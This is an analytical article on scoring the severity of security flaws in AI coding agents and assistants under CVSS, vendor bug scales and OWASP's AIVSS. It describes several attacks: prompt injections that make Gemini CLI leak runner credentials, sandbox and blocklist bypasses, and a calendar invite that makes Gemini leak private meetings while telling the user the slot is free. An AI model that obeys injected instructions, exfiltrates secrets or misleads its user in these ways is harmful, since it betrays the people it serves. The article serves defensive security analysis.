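In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged divides an agent into a model, which proposes actions, and a harness, the software that carries them out. The harness also holds the approval rules, the tool permissions and the limits on which files the agent may touch. Meged says the flaws were in the harness and prompt injection only delivered the attacks. That makes the vulnerable component easier to name than it was for LangChain.

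The harness runs on a host, which may be a developer's laptop or a runner, a computer that a service such as GitHub starts for one automated job. Programmers call such jobs continuous integration (CI) and use them to test proposed changes or sort bug reports with nobody watching. A sandbox may separate the agent's commands from the rest of the host. The runner often holds access tokens, which let the job act on the repository where the project keeps its code. Other people install the software built from that repository.

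OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces Google's advisory on two flaws in Gemini CLI that affect unattended jobs. The tool trusted whatever folder it started in and loaded settings from it, even if the folder contained a stranger's proposed change. It also ignored the operator's list of permitted commands when running in a mode that approves every action automatically.

The first flaw allowed an outsider's settings to run a command on the host before the agent's sandbox had started, according to Novee's report as quoted by The Hacker News (2026). This attack doesn't require the model to write anything. The second flaw works only if the model follows an instruction hidden in text such as a bug report.

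Another firm, Pillar Security, showed that an outsider could gain permission to change the code in Gemini CLI's own repository. Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE* explains that Google had tried to keep GitHub tokens away from the agent, but a different tool had saved credentials on the runner's disk. Pillar got the agent to send out those credentials, then used them to start another job and gain that permission. The Japanese site Mynavi News reports that Novee's attack could have compromised the same repository, and that tampered code could then have reached organisations that use the program.

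### What the 10.0 counts

In OSV's copy of the advisory, both flaws have the version 3.1 vector that Log4Shell received. Every value for the attack itself is at its worst, and the string ends with:

`S:C/C:H/I:H/A:H`

Google must have judged that the damage crossed a boundary to reach 10.0 under version 3.1, which stops at 9.8 when Scope is Unchanged. It made the same judgment under version 4.0 when it issued CVE-2026-12537 on 24 June. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) lists all six losses as High, which gives another 10.0. The flaw would score 9.3 if no loss outside the vulnerable system were High.

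Neither the advisory nor the CVE record names the outside system. The record has one sentence, which describes only the settings flaw and the resulting code execution on the host. Under the PDF-reader rule, the host belongs to the vulnerable system if the agent runs with the host's own permissions. The virtual-machine rule doesn't clearly support Google's score either, because the attack ran before there was a sandbox to break out of. An analyst who had only the record's sentence would have good reason to score the flaw no higher than 9.3, or 9.8 under version 3.1.

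The repository is a much better candidate for a subsequent system. GitHub controls who may change it, and Pillar gained that permission through the attack. The project had issued the tokens to its own jobs, not to a stranger. That is a reason to reject the valid-path argument, which a vendor could make because the tokens were genuine. The customer-records service counts as a subsequent system for the same reason.

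### How far down the chain to count

FIRST limits impact to a "reasonable, final outcome". In one of its examples, a web server reveals its administrator's password, and the analyst counts only a loss of confidentiality because the attacker may have nowhere to use the password. In another, the operating system reveals the same password to someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine. That person can log out and log back in as administrator, so the analyst counts losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

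The stolen GitHub credentials resemble the second case, since Pillar had somewhere to use them and did so.

| Link in the chain | What the researchers established | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | It loaded a stranger's settings or ignored the list of permitted commands | Vulnerable system |
| Runner | An outsider could run commands on it | Vulnerable system, unless the agent has a separate authority that the attack got past |
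| Tokens and keys | An outsider could steal them | Loss of confidentiality on the runner |
| Repository | Pillar obtained permission to change the code | Subsequent system |
| Computers of people who install the program | A tampered release could have reached them | Leave out |

The last row is the most debatable. Attacks of that sort do spread. The security firm AIR built a plugin that reached more than 26,000 agents before it was removed, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). AIR also found 925 agent skills, or add-on instructions, that had been hijacked from their original maintainers.

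But those figures concern other projects. For Gemini CLI, an outsider would still have had to get a change into a release unnoticed and then wait for people to install it. Google might be confident of that outcome because it knows its own release checks, but an outside analyst couldn't be.

Counting those computers wouldn't raise the score, because Google's vector already has the worst value for every type of loss. The flaw scores 10.0 whether the attacker can alter one repository or also reach everyone who installs from it. It would get the same Base score in a small private project as in Gemini CLI's repository, which has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub.

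The value in Google's score that is hardest to justify is SA:H, a High loss of availability outside the agent. Someone who can change a repository can delete its files, but GitHub would have kept running, so this is a loss of integrity, as it was for the graph database. Setting SA to None lowers the score only to 9.9.

The version 4.0 vector also ends in `U:Clear`, the lowest of four levels of Provider Urgency, an optional label that doesn't affect the score. Google probably chose it because the fix was two months old by then and the GitHub version of the agent runs the latest release by default. Readers who don't know this could be confused to see that label on a flaw with the highest possible severity.

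### Harmless steps that add up to a leak

Meged's other findings are harder to divide into separate flaws. In one pattern, the harness approves a command because the command only reads data, and a later stage publishes the output by default. Meged says neither decision is wrong alone, but together they leak secrets.

FIRST's guidance on chains assumes that an analyst can score each flaw separately. Here each step might score 0.0, so the analyst has to treat the handoff between steps as the flaw. The harness is then the vulnerable system, and any secrets it exposes count as a loss of its own confidentiality. The analyst has to apply the same test to whatever those secrets unlock as to the GitHub tokens.

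Vendors also differ in how much they put into one record. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that Anthropic patched Claude Code several times as Meged kept finding new bypasses, and eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316. Meged argues that paying for each bypass separately makes it look as if the vendor has fixed the problem when the underlying weakness remains. Google instead combined two flaws in one advisory and changed how the program decides what to trust. That addresses the cause more directly, but a single vector then has to describe both an attack that needs the model's cooperation and one that doesn't.

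### A second score of 7.8

INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a version 4.0 score of 10.0 and a version 3 score of 7.8 for the same record in *CVE-2026-12537* (2026). It does not identify who gave the lower score, but it was probably NVD. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) shows the status "Analyzed", which NVD uses for entries its staff have examined, and a last change on 2 July, the same date that INCIBE gives.

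Action1's *CVE-2026-12537*, a page from a company that sells patching software, puts 7.8 at the top and 10.0 in the text below. Its list of metrics has Attack Vector as Local, Attack Complexity as Low, no privileges and User Interaction as Required. Given those four values, the formula yields 7.8 only if Scope is Unchanged and all three losses are High. The two version 3 scores therefore differ on three metrics:

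| Attack Vector | User Interaction | Scope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Required | Unchanged | 7.8 |
| Local | None | Unchanged | 8.4 |
| Local | Required | Changed | 8.6 |
| Network | Required | Unchanged | 8.8 |
| Local | None | Changed | 9.3 |
| Network | None | Unchanged | 9.8 |
| Network | None | Changed | 10.0 |

"Required" is the hardest of the three lower values to defend. The advisory concerns jobs that run without a person, such as one that reviews changes submitted by the public. Some projects make a maintainer approve each job first, but that approval isn't part of a reasonable worst case.

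### Local or network?

Attack Vector is harder to decide. CERT/CC's *Attack Vector* explains that the metric exists because more people can attack a device over a network than can physically access it. By that reasoning, any flaw that a stranger can reach through GitHub should be scored as Network.

FIRST's rule is narrower because it depends on which program received the data. If a browser downloads a malicious document and a separate word processor opens it, a flaw in the word processor is rated Local. If the flaw is in the browser or one of its extensions, it is rated Network.

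Coding agents can fall into either category. An agent that fetches a web page receives the text directly, like the browser. An agent that reads files another program has already copied to the disk is more like the word processor, and by that comparison Gemini CLI's settings flaw is Local.

Google's record, however, covers both Gemini CLI and run-gemini-cli, the package that runs it inside GitHub jobs. A customer who installs the package may reasonably see the whole job as one system, and that system receives changes from strangers over the network. The Attack Vector can therefore depend on where the analyst draws the system's boundary, even before the analyst considers damage.

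FIRST lets a provider publish several Base scores when a flaw behaves differently across products or platforms, with text explaining each one. A provider that publishes only one score must use the highest. Google could have scored the command-line program lower and the GitHub package 10.0, but since it published a single score, 10.0 was correct.

Another FIRST rule further complicates the scoring of prompt injection. If an attack needs a network connection to succeed, its attack vector is Network even when the attack starts locally. FIRST's example is a local program tricked into sending sensitive data to an outside server. An instruction hidden in a file could therefore count as Network if it makes an agent leak a token, but as Local if it makes the agent delete a folder.

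### Three other coding agents

Scorers answered these questions differently for Codex CLI, MS-Agent and GitHub Copilot. The table shows the official scores and a competing score for MS-Agent.

| Flaw | Scored by | CVSS version | Attack Vector | User Interaction | Damage outside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59532, Codex CLI | Vendor's advisory | 4.0 | Network | Passive | SC, SI and SA None | 8.6 |
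| CVE-2026-2256, MS-Agent | CISA | 3.1 | Network | None | Scope Unchanged | 6.5 |
| CVE-2026-2256, MS-Agent | Mend.io | 4.0 | Network | None | SC, SI and SA None | 9.3 |
| CVE-2025-53773, GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | 3.1 | Local | Required | Scope Unchanged | 7.8 |

None of the scorers counted any damage outside the flawed system, although all three flaws could let an attacker run commands.

OpenAI's Codex CLI runs on the developer's own machine, in a sandbox meant to let it write only to the folder where the session began. OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) describes a bug in which the model could output a different working folder and Codex could treat that folder as the one the sandbox allowed. The agent could then write files and run commands wherever the Codex process had permission, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025). OpenAI's fix bases the limit on the folder where the user started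 the session.

This flaw resembles the one that let the mail assistant get past its project folder. Under FIRST's examples, such an escape counts as damage to a subsequent system, so SC, SI and SA would all be High, and the flaw would move to a set with a top score of 9.4. But FIRST's example applies only if the application offers users no way to reach the wider system. Codex users can start a session in any folder, so a scorer could reasonably argue for None. The argument against None seems stronger, because the sandbox existed to stop the model from choosing the folder for the user, and the attack reached folders the user hadn't picked.

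The High rating for loss of confidentiality (VC) is also doubtful. The bug didn't affect the sandbox's block on network access, so it isn't clear how an attacker would have received what the agent read. With VC set to Low or None, the top score for the set would be 7.2.

The vector's Network value has the same weakness. It fits if Codex itself fetched the malicious text, but not if the text was in a project that the developer had already downloaded. The public description doesn't specify which was the case. Nobody else seems to have scored the flaw, and Intruder lists NVD's status as "Deferred".

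**MS-Agent** is an open-source agent framework from ModelScope. Its shell tool checked commands against a list of forbidden patterns, but disguised commands could get past the check, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22697* (2026). CERT/CC issued the record for this flaw on 2 March 2026 (GCVE, 2026), and CISA gave it a score of 6.5. GCVE's copy of the NVD entry has the status "Awaiting Analysis".

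The 9.8 comes from Mend.io's *CVE-2026-2256* (2026), a commercial database page that also gives a version 4.0 score of 9.3. CISA and Mend.io agree on how easy the attack is but differ on the damage. CISA rates confidentiality and integrity Low and availability None, while Mend.io's version 4.0 ratings are High for all three. This difference accounts for the entire 3.3-point gap between the version 3 scores.

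Mend.io's rating fits the description better than CISA's. CISA's ratings have the same weakness as Red Hat's Low ratings for the Gmail flaw. They would suit an agent confined to a nearly empty container, but FIRST tells analysts to assume that a library runs with high privileges if it might. CISA's SSVC labels are also inconsistent. CISA rated the technical impact "partial" for MS-Agent and "total" for Gemini CLI, although both records describe an outsider running operating-system commands.

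Mend.io was right to count no subsequent system. A list of forbidden commands is a defence, but it doesn't govern who may use which files, so bypassing it doesn't cross from one security authority to another. The list might justify a rating of High Attack Complexity, which would lower the version 3.1 score from 9.8 to 8.1. Neither scorer chose that rating, perhaps because the check was so easy to evade.

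**GitHub Copilot.** CVE-2025-53773 could stop the coding assistant from asking the user to confirm its actions, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*. The assistant could then run shell commands unsupervised. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* calls the product "GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio", and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, although people often associate the flaw with Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's lighter code editor.

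Microsoft scores the flaw like the malicious document, in a vector that STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) gives in full. The developer opens a project and the damage happens on that machine, so the attack vector is Local and user interaction is Required. Scope Unchanged also fits if Copilot runs with the developer's own permissions. The confirmation prompt is there to get the user's consent and doesn't check anyone's access rights, which weakens the argument that it was a boundary.

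Intruder quotes a social-media post that gives the score as 9.6 without a vector. Changing Attack Vector to Network and Scope to Changed in Microsoft's vector would produce that score, but no official source supports 9.6.

In November 2025 Microsoft classified CVE-2025-64660, a flaw in Copilot and Visual Studio Code, as a Network attack rather than a Local one and scored it 8.0, according to STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025). That is close to the earlier flaw's score only because Microsoft also decided that the new attack needs a low-privileged account. Without that requirement it would score 8.8, a full point above the earlier flaw.

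The Codex vector, translated into version 3.1, is identical to the one for CVE-2025-64660 and scores 8.0 instead of 8.6. Copilot's 7.8 would become 8.5 in version 4.0. Most of the apparent gap between the Codex and Copilot flaws therefore comes from the version of the standard, not the agents. The choice of Attack Vector also matters less in version 4.0 for flaws like Copilot's, where switching from Local to Network adds 0.2 points, compared with 1.0 in version 3.1.

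### When the connected system is the attacker

In the cases so far, attacks harmed the connected systems. An attack can also come from a connected system, in which case it may not involve the model.

Help Net Security reports that AIR found such a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Developers can pin a plugin, or lock it to a reviewed version. The agents didn't verify that they had fetched that version, so whoever controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code. The harness installs the code by itself, sometimes in a background update. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents. By 18 September 2026, Microsoft had not fixed GitHub Copilot, and Google had deprecated Gemini CLI without patching it.

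One version of the attack works only if the service hosting the plugin allows a certain kind of name, which GitHub doesn't. This condition is a clear reason to set Attack Requirements to Present in CVSS 4.0, much clearer than the fact that a model follows the attacker's instructions only some of the time.

CVE-2025-6514 has a published score of 9.6 under CVSS version 3.1. The flaw is in mcp-remote, a small program that connects an AI application on a user's machine to an MCP server elsewhere. A malicious server could send a response that made mcp-remote run commands on the user's machine. The attack didn't require a model to read the response or write anything, so the scorer didn't have to judge how likely a model was to obey injected instructions, as they would for prompt injection. Attack Vector is also simple to score as Network, because mcp-remote itself receives the malicious response.

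In version 3.1, a score of 9.6 requires Scope Changed, because the nearest possible scores with Scope Unchanged are 9.4 and 9.8. But mcp-remote normally runs with the permissions of the user who started it, so under the PDF-reader rule the user's files are within the same scope. If a user has to connect to the malicious server and the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all High, the score with Scope Unchanged is 8.8, which is rated High instead of Critical.

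## Gemini, Google Calendar and the severity scales vendors use

Most of the flaws described so far have at least one published CVSS score. In January 2026, the security firm Miggo disclosed a flaw in Gemini, Google's AI assistant, but press accounts of it include no score. Gemini is a hosted assistant, run on Google's own servers. Google and Microsoft each have their own severity scale for flaws in AI products, and neither scale depends on a boundary between components.

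### From an invitation to a leaked calendar

Gemini answers questions about a user's schedule by reading the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of events in Google Calendar. In Miggo's attack, according to The Hacker News, an outsider sends the user an invitation with an instruction in the event's description. Nothing happens until the user asks Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they have any meetings on Tuesday.

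Gemini then reads the instruction along with the other events. It summarises the user's meetings for a chosen day, including private ones, and writes the summary into the description of a new event. The user sees only the reply "it's a free time slot", according to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026). Under many companies' calendar settings, the outsider could then read the summary. Google confirmed and fixed the flaw.

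The flaw is in Gemini, which treated an outsider's text as a request from the user. Calendar delivered the instruction, held the data that leaked, and displayed the summary to the outsider, all in accordance with its own rules.

Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, said the attack worked "without any direct user interaction". TechRepublic's *Google Gemini Flaw Let Attackers Access Private Calendar Data* explains more precisely that the victim didn't have to click anything, but the instruction had no effect until the victim asked Gemini a question.

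### Why a hosted flaw may have no public score

In the same article, The Hacker News lists CVE numbers for five flaws in other AI products, but none for this one. Neither Security Boulevard nor SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* gives a CVE number or a CVSS score. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards does have an entry for the flaw, *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposes Private Calendar Data* (2026).

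CVE records help owners find systems that need a patch. When a vendor repairs a service on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, so the vendor has less reason to publish a record. Some vendors publish one anyway, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak. Four of the five CVE numbers in The Hacker News's article are for flaws in the AI assistant The Librarian that exposed its provider's cloud systems.

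A vendor may also decide that its product has no flaw. The Hacker News reports that the security firm XM Cyber found a way for someone with minimal permissions to take over highly privileged service accounts in Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI. Google replied that the services were "working as intended". According to *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), AI flaws often exploit probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix.

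Under the policy in *Expanding Transparency*, Google will automatically release reports 30 days after the fix if researchers submit them on or after 1 December 2026 and they earn at least $10,000. Previously, Google allowed researchers to publish their findings but routinely released reports only for Chrome and ChromeOS. The policy doesn't name the AI reward programme or promise to publish CVSS scores.

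### What Google pays for

Google's scale for AI flaws is a price list. Its AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which it launched in October 2025, pays outside researchers who report flaws in its AI products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, say it brings the rewards for abuse and for security flaws under one set of rules. The two most valuable kinds of flaw are unauthorised actions and data theft. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* gives these maximum rewards:

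| Effect of the attack | Flagship products | Standard products |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a victim's account or data | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Steals sensitive data | $15,000 | $15,000 |

Flagship products include Search, the Gemini apps and core Workspace applications such as Calendar. Standard products include the developer tools AI Studio and Jules. For data theft from its other AI products, Google pays at most $10,000. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that bonuses for novelty and a well-written report can raise a payment to $30,000. Payments therefore don't reflect severity alone. Google pays up to $5,000 for lesser problems, such as flaws that help a phishing attack or let someone steal a model, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*.

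Google's programme covers some prompt injections, although SecurityWeek says it excludes them. OODA Loop repeats two of Google's examples of qualifying flaws, and both are prompt injections. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other summarises a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker. The exclusion makes sense for injections that change only what the model writes. Google wants people to report those through the product's feedback button, which Kotsovinos and Flynn explain also captures the model version and the user's context.

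A flaw nearly always has to affect another user to earn the top rewards, since both main categories require a victim. Even the phishing category requires an attacker to plant web code that persists and reaches other users. None of the categories SecurityWeek lists depends on whether the damage spread to another service or another firm's tenant. OODA Loop mentions an earlier attack in which a poisoned calendar event could open smart shutters and turn off the lights. That attack belongs in the top category because it did something the victim didn't want, not because it passed from Calendar to equipment in someone's home.

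### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft (2023) introduced its Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems as an extension of its "bug bar", the guide its staff use to rate reported flaws. A triage guide for Microsoft's engineers by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), which Microsoft has since updated, refers readers to it. The classification rates prompt injection as follows:

| What the attacker can do | Rating |
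|---|---|
| Steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no user interaction | Critical |
| The same, with some user interaction | Important |
| Influence the model's output | Content-related issue |

Microsoft gives content-related issues no severity rating and assesses them separately, under its principles for responsible AI. Its severity ratings are guidelines, and it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

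Other parts of the classification depend even more on whether the attack affects another user. If an attacker corrupts a model's training data, the flaw is Critical when the model makes decisions about other users or shows them its output, and Low when only the attacker is affected. Getting a model to reveal another user's input is Important if the input is confidential and Low if it is general or public. Getting it to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, is out of scope.

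Microsoft's classification has no row for damage to another service or another tenant. A person at a different company counts as another user, so leaking another customer's messages gets the same rating as leaking a colleague's. Microsoft can still treat the leak of another customer's messages as worse, because it reserves the right to decide how to rate flaws that the classification doesn't cover.

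Both companies therefore base severity mainly on whether an attack crosses from one person to another, rather than from one component to another as in CVSS. This avoids the dispute over EchoLeak's Scope, because the stolen data belonged to someone other than the attacker whether or not Copilot and the mailbox were one system. However, neither scale distinguishes an attack that empties one calendar from one that also reaches the victim's mail and files.

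### Rating the calendar flaw

Google's category for data theft fits the calendar flaw well, because the category's email example is almost the same attack. The maximum reward would then be $15,000 before bonuses. The top category, with a maximum of $20,000, requires "a clear security impact", and the event that Gemini added to the victim's calendar had little impact apart from the leak. A researcher could still argue for $20,000 because Gemini did add the event, and because Google told SecurityWeek's readers to expect the highest reward its tables allow. None of the press accounts mentions what Google paid, if anything.

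On Microsoft's scale the flaw would be Critical or Important, depending on whether asking a question counts as user interaction. Microsoft gives "zero click" as an example of no interaction and "one or more clicks" as an example of interaction. A typed question doesn't clearly fit either example. Microsoft would probably choose Critical, because it scored EchoLeak as needing no user interaction (UI:N) even though that attack also required the user to ask a question. Important fits the wording of the scale better, though, because the attack can't start until the user does something.

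A confirmation step would have made the severity rating easier to choose. In a post on its defences against prompt injection, Google says Gemini may ask the user to confirm risky operations, such as deleting a calendar event. Miggo's attack created an event rather than deleting one. If Gemini had asked for approval first, the flaw would clearly have been Important, and an attentive user might have stopped the leak.

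The CVSS 3.1 vectors below are this reference's own scoring, not Google's or Miggo's. Both begin with the same string:

`CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R`

The two endings differ only in Scope, and each is shown with the score it produces:

```
S:U/C:H/I:L/A:N    7.1
S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N    8.2
```

Anyone who knows the victim's address can send an invitation, so the attack comes over the network and needs no privileges. User interaction is Required because the victim has to ask Gemini a question. Integrity is Low because the outsider can add an event and dictate Gemini's reply, but Miggo didn't show that the outsider could change existing events. The outsider can read the summary only under some calendar settings, but Miggo says many companies use those settings, so they count as a reasonable configuration.

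The best argument for Scope Changed is that Calendar has its own privacy controls, which determine who can see a meeting's details. Miggo says its attack bypassed those controls, so NVD's usual objection about unnamed boundaries would be harder to make here than it was for EchoLeak.

But Calendar's privacy controls separate the user from other people, and Gemini read the private meetings with the user's permission and created the new event in the user's name. No check between Gemini and Calendar failed. Scope Unchanged, which gives a score of 7.1, is therefore the better reading, though the case for it is weaker than for EchoLeak.

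Two of the other values affect the result as much as Scope does, or more:

| Vector | Scope Unchanged | Scope Changed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| No user interaction (UI:N) | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Low loss of confidentiality (C:L) | 5.4 | 6.1 |

With UI:N and Scope Changed, the vector is the same as the one Microsoft gave EchoLeak. C:H is more convincing than C:L, because the outsider picks the day and the summary includes meetings that the user had marked private. A single entry could reveal that a company is negotiating a takeover. A scorer could still defend C:L, because the outsider gets a summary of one day's meetings and not the whole calendar.

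### Security flaws and harmful output

Google and Microsoft exclude problems that involve only a model's text output, while the bug-bounty company Intigriti pays for them on a separate scale. Bounty programmes usually tie payment to technical severity, so a Critical finding earns more than a High one. Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, argues that this link works for the security of AI systems but not for their safety, a term Barlow uses to cover harmful, misleading or otherwise unacceptable behaviour.

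Barlow's example of a security flaw is a shop's chatbot that can look up orders. If a prompt injection makes it reveal another customer's order, that is a loss of confidentiality, so CVSS applies. Barlow's example of a safety problem is a model that produces hateful language on demand. CVSS doesn't apply there because no data leaks, nobody misuses a tool, and the damage is to the company's reputation.

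For safety findings, Intigriti and the customer draw up a severity table together, based on the kind of harm, who sees the output, how exposed the output is and what the customer fears most. Hateful text in an advertisement for a children's book would rank far above the same text on an internal page. Barlow also wants programmes to pay for how severe and repeatable the result is, not for how clever the method is. Intigriti sells this service, so it has a commercial interest in claiming that CVSS isn't enough, but the hateful-text example supports the claim on its own.

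Prompt injection can fall on either side of Barlow's line, depending on the result. 0DIN, which also runs a bounty programme for AI flaws, accordingly rates its severity from Low to High.

False output is harder to place on a severity scale. Suppose a lawyer has a court hearing in the calendar on Tuesday and asks Gemini about that day. An outsider's invitation makes Gemini reply that the time is free, so the lawyer accepts another engagement and misses the hearing. This attack differs only slightly from Miggo's, in which the outsider also dictated Gemini's reply, in that case to hide the theft.

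This case can be given a CVSS score because an unauthorised outsider controlled Gemini's response to its user. Barlow lists misleading responses among the safety problems, which are normally outside CVSS, but allows a score when the behaviour results from a technical flaw that affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. With a Low loss of integrity as the only damage and Scope Unchanged, the score is 4.3, or Medium. The score excludes the user's own loss, as it did with the false bank details.

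Now suppose that the outsider makes Gemini move the lie into the calendar, by adding an event that says the court has postponed the hearing. The lawyer misses the hearing just the same. An outsider could send such an event as an invitation without any flaw, but one that Gemini created would appear to be the lawyer's own, which makes it more believable. The scales treat the variants very differently:

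| What misleads the lawyer | CVSS 3.1 | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false answer that an outsider dictated | 4.3 | Probably no reward | Content-related issue |
| A false event that an outsider had Gemini create | 4.3 | Up to $20,000, if the security impact is clear | Critical or Important, if creating an event is a privileged action |
| A false answer that Gemini gave by mistake | None | Product feedback | Not in the table |

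The first two rows have the same cause, victim and CVSS score, but Google and Microsoft classify them differently because Gemini used a tool in one and only wrote text in the other. That is a sensible shortcut for sorting thousands of reports, since most odd output is harmless. It works badly when the user relies on the output, because the user then does the damage that the attacker would otherwise need a tool to do.

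The last row has no attack for CVSS to rate, although the lawyer loses just as much. Intigriti's approach is the only one of the four that could rate all three cases by that loss. A law firm could put missed hearings at the top of its table, while a firm that uses Gemini to book meeting rooms could put wrong times near the bottom. Each firm's ratings would suit its own business but couldn't be compared with the other's, and neither table would help Google decide which flaw to fix first.

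## OWASP's proposal to score what an agent is able to do

Google and Microsoft rate what an attack did to its victim, while the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) also rates what the attacked agent can do. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, runs the project. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) said version 1.0 would follow in 2026, but OWASP doesn't appear to have published anything later than 0.8 by early December.

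OWASP argues that CVSS understates flaws in agents. In ordinary software, the application's permissions limit the harm a flaw can do. An agent can chain several flaws together to reach a goal, turn a sentence into commands for other software, and behave differently each time it runs. OWASP calls these abilities a "force multiplier". Its example is an SQL injection with a CVSS score of 8.0, which it considers dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

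That example is weaker than it looks, because an attacker who can read the whole database has already caused a High loss of confidentiality, however the data gets out. If the agent also gives the attacker access to a second system, CVSS 4.0 can record the damage there under SC, SI and SA. OWASP has a better case when nobody can predict what the agent will do with its access. FIRST tells analysts to count only outcomes they are confident an attacker can reach, which could exclude many outcomes when an agent chooses its own steps.

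### Ten factors and a formula

The analyst begins with a CVSS 4.0 score. OWASP rejects version 3.1 scores as inputs, mainly because 4.0 separates damage to the vulnerable system from damage to subsequent systems. The analyst then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors:

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: can it act without human approval? | A person is always in the loop | Only in sandboxes or non-critical work | Yes, in production or critical systems |
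| Tools: how broad and powerful are they? | None, or read-only | Reading and writing, within tight limits | Broad, high-authority tools |
| Language: does ordinary language control it? | Structured inputs only | For questions and retrieval, not for actions | Prompts drive tools and planning |
| Context: does it act on its surroundings? | No | On narrow signals | On broad signals |
| Non-determinism: can the same input give different outcomes? | No | Within strict guardrails | Yes, with weak guardrails |
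| Opacity: can people trace its decisions? | Fully | Partly | Barely |
| Persistence: does it keep memory? | No | Within a session | Across sessions |
| Identity: can it change roles while running? | Fixed account | Limited changes | Assumes roles or crosses tenant boundaries |
| Multi-agent: does it work with other agents or services? | No | With one or two known agents | In complex groups |
| Self-modification: can it change its goals, tools or code? | No | Only its prompts or settings | It alters tools or control flow, or runs code |

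The tools, identity and multi-agent factors reflect an agent's reach into other systems, but they carry no more weight than the other factors. Having complex links to other agents adds as much to an agent's score as being hard to audit adds to an isolated agent's score.

The sum of the factors goes into this formula, where AARS stands for Agentic AI Risk Score:

```
AARS  = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier
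AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor
```

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if neither is known. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because an attack written in plain language takes little work to reuse. The mitigation factor is 1 by default and for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial defences and 0.67 for strong, tested ones. OWASP rounds the result to the nearest tenth and applies the CVSS severity bands.

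The agent factors therefore raise a flaw's score part of the way from its CVSS score to 10. With default settings and a factor sum of 7.5, they raise it about 73% of the way. Two flaws in an agent with that sum that are one point apart under CVSS are 0.27 points apart under AIVSS. Even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 gets 7.3, which is High. Seven of OWASP's ten worked examples have a factor sum of at least 7.5.

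OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same band as equivalent when they decide what to fix. Under CVSS, three of its ten examples are Critical, three are High, three are Medium and one is Low. Under AIVSS, seven are Critical and three are High, so the new score is less useful for choosing among them.

OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor, but strong mitigation can lower the final score below it because the mitigation factor multiplies the CVSS score too. No flaw in a strongly protected agent can score above 6.7, even if its CVSS score is 10.0.

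### One of OWASP's examples, line by line

Among the examples, the score increases most for a flaw that lets an attacker gradually shift the goals of a long-running online assistant through a series of prompts. The assistant then gives inaccurate results without alerting the software that monitors it. OWASP gives the flaw a CVSS score of 2.1. The CVSS vector describes a network attack of high complexity that needs active user interaction but no privileges. The only damage is Low losses of confidentiality and integrity in the assistant itself.

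For the agent factors, OWASP sets autonomy to 0.5, and tools, identity and multi-agent to 0. The other six factors each get 1.

```
Factor sum = 0.5 + 6 × 1 = 6.5
Gap        = 10 − 2.1 = 7.9
AARS       = 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98
AIVSS      = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.08, rounded to 7.1
```

OWASP's arithmetic is right, but several of the inputs are doubtful. OWASP chose Active user interaction (UI:A) because "the attacker must engage in a dialogue". In CVSS, User Interaction covers only people other than the attacker. If nobody else has to take part, the value is None and the CVSS score is 6.3. If the harm depended on another person using the assistant, Passive would be defensible and the score would be 2.3.

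Some factor values in this example are also higher than OWASP's own definitions support. Language gets 1, which is defined as prompts that drive tools, but the assistant has no relevant tools. Context gets 1, although the signals come from a single series of conversations. Self-modification gets 1 because the assistant's goals drift, but a 1 requires it to alter tools or control flow, or to run code. Setting all three to 0.5 lowers the factor sum to 5.0.

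| CVSS score | Factor sum 6.5 | Factor sum 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (UI:A) | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| 6.3 (UI:N) | 8.6 | 8.1 |

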